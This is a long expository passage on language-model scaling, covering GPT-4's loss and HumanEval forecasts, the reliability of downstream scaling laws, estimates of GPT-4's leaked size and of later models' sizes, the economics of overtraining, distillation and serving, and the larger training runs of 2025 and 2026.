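OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models, the largest of which used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. C is training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from it, and measured the loss on its own computer code that the model had not trained on. The prediction was highly accurate.

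*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recovered the data points from OpenAI's published graph and found that they cover about ten orders of magnitude in compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, where the laws contradicted each other. GPT-4 used more than ten times that much compute, and its loss still matched the forecast. This shows that nothing unexpected happened to a well-planned model in the region where the 2020 formulas failed, though it does not vindicate those formulas, which had no constant term.

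OpenAI also forecast one of GPT-4's abilities, writing short Python programs, using a benchmark called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. The average logarithm of this rate followed a power law in compute, which OpenAI extrapolated to GPT-4 from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. Like the smoother measures that Schaeffer and colleagues recommended, the logarithm makes small improvements visible, such as a rise from 0.1% to 1%.

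OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the group shown in the report and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This method works only for problems that every small model solves at least occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore excludes abilities that are entirely new in larger models, the kind Wei and colleagues described. OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

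### How often task scores are predictable

Other researchers have had less success with forecasts for particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They looked for a smooth relation of the form

y = a × e^(cx) + b,

where y is the score on the task and x is a measure of how well the model predicts text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the others the scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

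Small changes in method could alter how performance changed with scale. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's models improved smoothly while the other's rose and fell. One difference between the groups' tests was the number of answer options. On BoolQ, the yes-or-no questions on which nostalgebraist and dxu had disagreed, one study showed a trend that the other didn't, because the second study's models were too similar in loss.

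The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. In one comparison, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster at answering questions than models trained on another, as their loss on web text fell. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on the second collection seemed to improve faster.

These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI's forecasts covered a single family of models trained by the same methods, and one of the forecasts concerned only loss. Lourie and colleagues studied much smaller models from public research, which often score near chance, and said that better techniques might make forecasts more reliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but does not remove it. It also cites evidence that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data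 stay the same, even if the network's size or design changes. This supports Finnveden's 2020 assumption that models with equal loss would do equally well, but only for models trained on the same text.

### Whether the returns diminish

Scaling may not be worthwhile even if its effect on loss is perfectly predictable. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and each further 11% reduction requires another tenfold increase. Critics have concluded that scaling brings diminishing returns.

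Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reply with an argument like janus's: small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. Setting this to one half and solving for *H* gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

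H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 steps |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can do tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a single-step test. When the per-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can do.

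Sinha and colleagues tested whether larger models stay accurate over more steps, using a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number. In every turn, the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. They tested open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. The researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

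The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task, but in the experiment it fell. Sinha and colleagues found one reason by inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models were just as prone to this. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and they could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, failed at four steps without such reasoning, while the version trained to reason managed over 100.

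The formula shows why a lower error rate is valuable, but not how much compute it takes to get one. If errors per step fell only as fast as the loss in the 2020 law, ten times the compute would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by about 12%. For larger gains, errors on the steps that matter must fall much faster than the average loss. This can happen. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss on LAMBADA's hard final words fell by half, while the loss on ordinary text fell by about a sixth. Researchers have to measure whether it happens on a given kind of work.

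### How much of the progress came from scale

The models in the MMLU table differ in more than compute, and some of the improvement since GPT-3 came from other changes. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained specifically to answer questions, scored 48.9% on MMLU in 2020. That was 5 points more than GPT-3, which had 16 times as many parameters.

Users noticed the training of models to follow instructions more than any other change. InstructGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2022, was GPT-3 with this extra training, and ChatGPT grew out of it. The effect on measured knowledge was smaller. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, scored 75.2% on MMLU, 4.5 points above U-PaLM. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback, so its exam results came mostly from pretraining.

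Step-by-step, or chain-of-thought, prompting asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen described the gains from such techniques as "really striking". The techniques required no extra training, but they depended on scale. Wei and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting helped with maths word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Instruction training showed a similar threshold in one Google study, where it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Another group soon got instruction training to work on smaller models of a different design, so the threshold was not general.

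Developers later began routinely training models to reason at length. Epoch AI finds that among models without such training, the best score on its index rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 until early 2025. Among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. Training compute also grew over those years, so the difference does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

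Researchers have tried to measure how much better methods have contributed to pretraining by estimating how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same loss with them. In an influential 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used in training runs grew by about seven orders of magnitude. By these figures, compute accounts for a little over 60% of the combined progress on a logarithmic scale, and better methods account for the rest.

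Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubted that the two can be separated in this way. They took a small modern transformer and undid individual improvements from the previous decade, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order. Most of these had each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training about 8 times more compute-efficient at small scale. Adding other studies' estimates for better text, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs still left the total gain below 100 times.

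The missing gains appeared when they varied the scale. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with compute, from about 8 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the trends give these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
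| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help developers with a lot of compute much more. Someone who trained only tiny models would have gained perhaps 20-fold over the same decade. On this account, much of what looks like progress in methods results from scaling, because developers could benefit from the better methods only by building larger models.

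The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. The researchers also had to assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Chinchilla's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests another possible reason, that developers looked for methods that work at large scale because they were expanding their compute anyway. In that case, developers with less compute might have found better methods for small models.

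Most of the gain in the table also came before GPT-3, which was already a transformer. The largest change after 2020 that Gundlach and colleagues counted was the Chinchilla correction, equivalent to using about 3.7 times as much compute. GPT-4 used over 30 times as much compute as GPT-3, so by this count scale contributed more than better pretraining methods to the progress between them. The count leaves out instruction training, step-by-step reasoning and better training text. Better training text seems to have given Gopher most of its 16-point lead over GPT-3.

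## GPT-4 and the smaller models that came after it, 2022 to 2024

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the number of parameters, the hardware, the training compute or the make-up of the dataset, citing competition and safety. Almost everything outsiders know about GPT-4's size comes from leaks and from estimates that rely on them.

### What leaked about GPT-4

In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. In July *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave paying subscribers a fuller account, details of which soon leaked. The Decoder's *GPT-4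 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which are used for each token. It also lists 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of about $63 million.

The two accounts give the same total but different numbers of experts. The matching total is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both accounts may come from the same few people.

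Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the number of chips and the length of training, and labels the figure low-precision. The estimate is consistent with rumours that OpenAI used 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, which would perform between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in three months at 40% of peak speed.

The leaked numbers also fit together. Two experts of 111 billion parameters make 222 billion, and every token also passes through some parts of the network that all tokens share. Working backwards from the compute gives

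(2.1 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 1.3 × 10¹³) = 270 billion active parameters,

which leaves about 48 billion for the shared parts. At $1.50 per chip-hour and 40% of peak speed, the run would have cost $70 million, close to the leaked figure.

### Whether GPT-4 was the missing successor

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (leaked or estimated) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10 times |
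| Active parameters | 175 billion | about 270 billion | 1.5 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 13 trillion | 43 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 times |

GPT-4 had ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3, but it wasn't the largest model by that measure. Wu Dao 2.0 had about as many in 2021, and Alibaba's M6-10T had more than five times as many. GPT-4 had half as many active parameters as PaLM, but it stood out in training compute, using more than eight times as much.

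Training compute is the most important measure here because the scaling laws relate it to loss. By that measure, GPT-4 was the awaited successor to GPT-3, or very nearly. Patel and Wong report that OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3, and GPT-4 used 67 times GPT-3's compute. It was probably also a better model than a hundredfold run in 2020 would have produced. A run that followed that year's advice would have done no better than a well-planned one with about 21 times GPT-3's compute, and GPT-4 used three times that.

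A full hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-3 came a little later, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 160 times as much as GPT-3, though this estimate is also low-precision.

The pause ended inside OpenAI in August 2022, when the company finished training GPT-4, 27 months after the GPT-3 paper. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company spent the following months testing and adjusting the model, with help from more than 50 outside experts. The pause ended for the public in March 2023, after 34 months. GPT-4 looked like a leap because the public had seen so little in between, but a 67-fold increase in training compute over 34 months is a doubling every 5.6 months, slightly faster than the six-month average for notable models.

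### Altman on the end of giant models

A month after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the field was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that OpenAI would make its models better in other ways. In *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, Meyer (2023) suspected that cost was part of the reason, since GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million to train. VentureBeat also blamed diminishing returns, and quoted Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival company Cohere, as saying that developers "may have made models larger than necessary". AIwire (2023) reported that Altman said the same month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

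Altman objected to treating parameter count as a measure of quality, a narrower complaint than the headlines suggested. He compared the focus on parameter count to chipmakers' race for higher clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. He added that parameter counts would probably still rise.

Weeks later Altman met about 20 developers, including Raza Habib of the software company Humanloop. In his published notes on the meeting, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, Habib (2023) wrote that the headlines had misrepresented the remark and that OpenAI's internal data showed the scaling laws still holding. He added that OpenAI could not keep enlarging its models by orders of magnitude, but would probably double or triple their size each year.

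At that rate, models would have grown from 1.8 trillion parameters to roughly 6 to 12 trillion by the end of 2024. The models OpenAI sold seem to have become much smaller instead, so the misread headline was a more accurate forecast than the correction.

### How Erdil estimated the size of secret models

In December 2024 Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company had published a figure. Erdil based these estimates mainly on the companies' prices and how fast their models produced text.

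| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for one user | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | – |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion |

A model's speed and price are clues to its size. To generate each token, chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and with large models this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A smaller model has fewer parameters to read, so it can generate text faster. It also occupies fewer chips, so each token costs less.

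But a company can run the same model faster by serving fewer users at once, which raises the cost per token. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to plot this trade-off for GPT-4 and for hypothetical scaled-down versions of it, running on NVIDIA's H200 chips at $3 an hour. He calculated that the model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size for OpenAI to reach GPT-4o's speed comfortably and still make money at its price.

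Erdil thought the estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion. The estimate depends on a guess about OpenAI's profit margin and on the leaked size of GPT-4. Better software, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, would also make a model faster and cheaper without removing any parameters.

Erdil's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, because a highly optimised system might have been able to run even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without a loss. He concluded that Sonnet was smaller than GPT-4 because Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, and because the model hardly slowed down when given 100,000 tokens of text.

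Models with published sizes are better evidence that the leading models could shrink. Meta's Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion. Both are dense, and both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Whatever the size of GPT-4o, a developer in 2024 could beat GPT-4 with less than a tenth of its parameters.

Training compute did not shrink along with the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6 × 10²⁵, both more than GPT-4. It inferred these figures from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to show that compute rose, but they make a fall of near eightfold unlikely.

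The estimates for GPT-4o's size and compute are hard to reconcile. A dense model with 200 billion parameters would have needed 32 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, about twice as many as Meta used for Llama 3. If GPT-4o activated only 15% of its parameters per token, as GPT-4 did, it would have needed about 210 trillion. Either GPT-4o used a much larger share of its parameters for each token, or one of the estimates is wrong. The compute estimate may well be too high, since a model that scores unusually well for its compute will appear to have used more.

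### Demand after ChatGPT

OpenAI designed GPT-4 before it had a product with a mass audience. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after it finished training GPT-4, and ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Fortune (2025). By December 2022, Altman was calling the cost of running ChatGPT "eye-watering", as Taylor (2023) recalled.

The amount of text that OpenAI's models produced each day grew roughly twentyfold in about three years. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) gives an average of 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021. Griffin's *ChatGPT creators OpenAI are generating 100 billion words per day, CEO says* (2024) reports Altman's figure of about 100 billion by February 2024.

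According to Habib's notes, OpenAI was so short of chips in the spring of 2023 that it could not offer GPT-4's longer text window to more customers, and developers complained most about slow and unreliable service. Altman named a cheaper and faster GPT-4 as the top priority for the year. The notes are one guest's account, but they are the most direct evidence that demand pushed OpenAI towards smaller models.

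Patel and Wong went further and called training costs "irrelevant". They argued that companies of this size could easily afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, whereas serving a model to the public cost several times as much as training it.

### Why it pays to train a small model for longer

A company that expects many users can save money by overtraining, which means training a model on more tokens than the compute-optimal number for its size. The smaller model takes more compute to train to a given loss but less to run. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add up both costs:

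total compute = 6ND + 2NT

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. T is the number of tokens the model processes for users over its lifetime, including their prompts. N appears in both terms but D appears only in the first, so when T is large, the developer should use a smaller model and compensate by training it on more tokens.

Take a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and ask how much text a model half as large needs to reach the same loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the parameters raises the loss due to limited size from 0.0815 to 0.1037 nats. The loss due to limited text must fall by the same 0.0222, from 0.0752 to 0.0530. Setting

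2085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.0530

gives D = 3.65 trillion tokens, 2.6 times as many as the larger model needs. Training takes 7.66 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.88 × 10²³, or 30% more.

Each token served then costs 70 billion operations instead of 140 billion. The smaller model has repaid its extra training after

(7.66 × 10²³ − 5.88 × 10²³) / (7 × 10¹⁰) = 2.5 trillion tokens.

| Tokens served | Total compute, 70 billion parameters (FLOP) | Total compute, 35 billion parameters (FLOP) |
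|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| 1 trillion | 7.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 2.5 trillion | 9.4 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²³ |
| 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |

In March 2021, OpenAI's models together produced about 6 billion tokens a day, and would have taken 14 months to reach the threshold of 2.5 trillion. At OpenAI's February 2024 rate, this would have taken 19 days. According to *Output per frontier AI model*, a single small model, GPT-4o mini, was processing over 200 billion tokens a day in July 2024, enough to pass that threshold in under two weeks. Google (2025) reported that the monthly total across its products rose from 9.7 trillion tokens to over 480 trillion within a year.

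Savings in total compute become harder to achieve as the model shrinks. Halving it again, to 17.5 billion parameters, would require about 29 trillion training tokens and five times the original training compute. Its combined training and serving compute would fall below that of the 35-billion-parameter model only after it had served about 66 trillion tokens. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of training text would let the model match the original, because the loss due to its limited size alone would exceed the original's loss from limited size and limited text combined.

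The formula is also least reliable in these extreme cases. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, so the results did not support an earlier suggestion that small models eventually stop improving. But the loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted only to ordinary training runs would predict. The 35-billion-parameter model, with 104 tokens per parameter, is at the edge of the ordinary range, so its true break-even point is probably somewhat later than 2.5 trillion tokens.

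However, the formula counts operations and doesn't account for how efficiently the chips are used. Chips that generate text spend much of their time idle while parameters load from memory, so an operation usually costs more in serving than in training. The break-even point therefore comes earlier when measured in money than in operations.

Meta's Llama models are an example of the policy. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both came in a 70-billion-parameter version. Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, or 214 tokens per parameter, which took more than seven times as much compute.

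The move to the Chinchilla rule, another cause Erdil lists, may explain why GPT-4 had fewer active parameters than PaLM, but it does little to explain why the models after GPT-4 shrank. According to the leaked figures, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 on about 48 tokens per active parameter, more than twice the rule's ratio.

### Distillation

A developer can also improve a small model by training it to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. In the simplest version, the large model writes text and the small one trains on it. With access to the large model's internals, the developer can instead train the small model to match its probabilities for every possible next token. These probabilities provide much more information per token than ordinary text, which shows only which token came next.

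Erdil thought that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied this for Sonnet. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that its training involved no larger or more expensive model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The claim about GPT-4o has been neither confirmed nor denied. Chintala had speculated in June 2023 that OpenAI might have compressed GPT-4 into a smaller model.

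If a company sells models distilled from a larger one, their size doesn't show how large a model it has trained. It could keep a giant model in-house and sell only the smaller ones distilled from it.

### Reasoning at length

Before reasoning models, a model that wrote at human reading speed was fast enough. Erdil pointed out that reasoning models have to be faster, because they generate many tokens that the user never sees. If a model generates ten tokens of reasoning for every token it shows, a 500-token answer requires 5,500 tokens. At GPT-4 Turbo's top speed of 55 tokens a second, the user waits 100 seconds for the full answer. At 150 tokens a second, the wait is 37 seconds.

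Reasoning is a weak explanation for the first small models, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the first reasoning models didn't appear until that September. OpenAI may have planned ahead, but reasoning better explains why models stayed small than why they first shrank.

### The memory of connected chips

Server memory also limits model size. The H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A standard server joins eight H100s with links much faster than those between servers, so they can work almost as one chip with 640 gigabytes, each reading its share of the parameters at the same time. If a model is too large for one server, the operator has to divide its layers among several. Each token then passes through the servers in turn, and their reading times add up.

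In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few experts, but a server processes tokens from many users at once. Together those tokens use nearly all the experts, so the chips still have to store and read almost the whole model.

A rough calculation shows how tight the limit was. An H100 takes about 20 milliseconds to read all its memory. Suppose half the memory holds parameters and half holds stored values from users' conversations. Reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds per server. Reading the stored values adds 10 milliseconds in total, because each server in a longer chain works on a smaller fraction of the users at a time. Suppose also the software gets three tokens out of each pass by guessing ahead and checking the guesses.

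| Servers in the chain | Highest speed per user (tokens per second) | Largest model at 2 bytes per parameter | Largest model at half a byte per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 160 billion | 640 billion |
| 2 | 100 | 320 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 3 | 75 | 480 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| 12 | 23 | 1.9 trillion | 7.7 trillion |

These are upper limits, since they leave out the time for arithmetic and for communication between servers. To reach GPT-4o's 100 to 150 tokens a second on H100s, OpenAI would have had to fit the model into one or two servers. A dense model sized by the Chinchilla rule for GPT-4o's estimated compute would have about 560 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, that model would need four servers and could generate at most 60 tokens a second.

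GPT-4 was hard to serve efficiently. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran it on clusters of 128 chips, arranged as 16 groups of eight in sequence. Generating a token with GPT-4 cost three times as much as with GPT-3, although it used only about 1.5 times as many parameters, because the larger clusters used their chips less efficiently.

Dense models reached the limit sooner. Patel and Wong calculated that a dense model with a trillion parameters could not produce 33 tokens a second, about the pace of a very fast reader, on a server with eight H100s. They put the practical limit for dense models at around 300 billion parameters.

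The limit applies only to serving a model quickly and cheaply, not to training, where no user is waiting for the next token. Erdil thought that 2024 hardware could serve even a model with 100 trillion parameters, but at 10 to 20 tokens a second and about $3,000 per million tokens. Few customers would pay that, because it approaches the cost of hiring a person to do the work.

NVIDIA's next generation of hardware raised the limit by joining 72 chip packages in one rack with about 14 terabytes of memory, 22 times as much as a server with eight H100s. Erdil expected better hardware to make larger models worthwhile again. He also thought the jump in demand after ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat at the same pace. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that the largest would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that.

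## From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the return of larger training runs

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist when it trained GPT-4, said that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end". The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, contrasted this with an interview from a year earlier. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI was close to running out of data, Sutskever called the situation "still quite good".

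Lee also pointed out that the largest models were missing. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024 and then removed the date from its website. Google had not released a large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a year earlier. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

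Patel's firm SemiAnalysis disputed this. It reported that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved with scale as expected, and that Anthropic was using it to write training text for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to grade Sonnet's answers. Anthropic's chief executive denies the last part. Lee thought both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just begun charging $200 a month for its best model, so customers would evidently pay for a large improvement. Lee therefore expected a company with a dramatically better model to sell it at a high price instead of keeping it in-house.

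Lee's argument is about price and doesn't show that the scaling laws had failed. Anthropic charged five times as much for output from Claude 3 Opus as from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A larger model could have the loss the scaling laws predicted and still not be worth five times the price.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released a much larger model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and it disappointed many people. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster".

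Scores on Epoch AI's capability index give a more favourable picture.

| Model | Released | Trained to reason at length | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | yes | 146.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |

GPT-4.5 had the highest score so far of any model without reasoning training. It scored two points above the straight line that Epoch AI fits through the record-holders among these models, including GPT-4.5. But o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier, scored five points higher than GPT-4.5.

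GPT-5 followed in August and scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new whole-number generation of GPT. GPT-5 broke that pattern and very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5.

### Cheaper gains or falling returns

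Epoch AI's explanation starts with the compute needed for reasoning training, which is part of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. They then found that tripling the small amount used for post-training helped at least as much as tripling the large amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still get an equally good model.

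Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. If a model like GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. These sums cover only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025.

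Two Chinese models support the claim that reasoning training took little compute for what it achieved. DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, so the two share the same pretraining. V3 scored 133.1 on the index in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 a month later. The best models without reasoning training had been gaining six points a year, and at that rate the same improvement would have taken about 13 months.

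OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same treatment, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Each experiment with reasoning training requires the model to generate a lot of text, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and the problems used for training take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

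Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. A rough calculation gives a higher number. He put the H100 at about three times the speed of the A100, which does 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak. In 90 days, one H100 would therefore do about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, and the run would need

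10²⁷ / (2.9 × 10²¹) = about 340,000 chips.

Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to serve users, which would have left about 280,000 chips for everything else. On these figures, OpenAI could not have finished the run in three months without cutting service to users. A slower run was possible, but it would have stopped nearly all other research.

Sceptics offered the simpler explanation that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models enough. They could point to Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller rivals. On the index it scored four points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three below GPT-5. Lohn, who wrote *Scaling AI*, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Epoch AI adds that Meta's very large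 Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat the best competing models either.

Both sides could agree that in 2025 an extra dollar spent on reasoning training improved a model more than one spent on pretraining. They disagreed about whether this would last. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead, it's just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch AI also expected reasoning to catch up, based on an estimate that developers could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, it would use just as much after eight months and would no longer be a cheap way to improve models. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

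The sceptics' evidence was also weaker than it looked. The scaling laws had implied diminishing returns from the start, so showing that scaling had got worse would require a large model whose loss was above the predicted curve. Disappointing scores on coding tests and a decision not to sell a model do not show this.

### The giant models of 2026

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the project. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) relays the report and adds that the model could be close in size to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced system.

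OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the model's training run was the company's largest, using more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas. The table shows how certain the main figures are.

| Model | Developer | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion parameters | stated as fact in the press |
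| Claude Mythos | Anthropic | possibly near 10 trillion parameters | reported, from unnamed sources |
| Unnamed model, in training in August | ByteDance | up to 10 trillion parameters | reported, from unnamed sources |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | more than 100,000 chips | stated by the company |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute | estimated by Epoch AI |

ByteDance's model is almost certainly a mixture-of-experts model. A dense model of that size, trained by the Chinchilla rule, would need 13 times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra and about half the effective stock of public text. Alibaba's M6-10T, from 2021, had at least as many parameters as ByteDance's model reportedly has, but training a network of that size with a lot of compute would be new.

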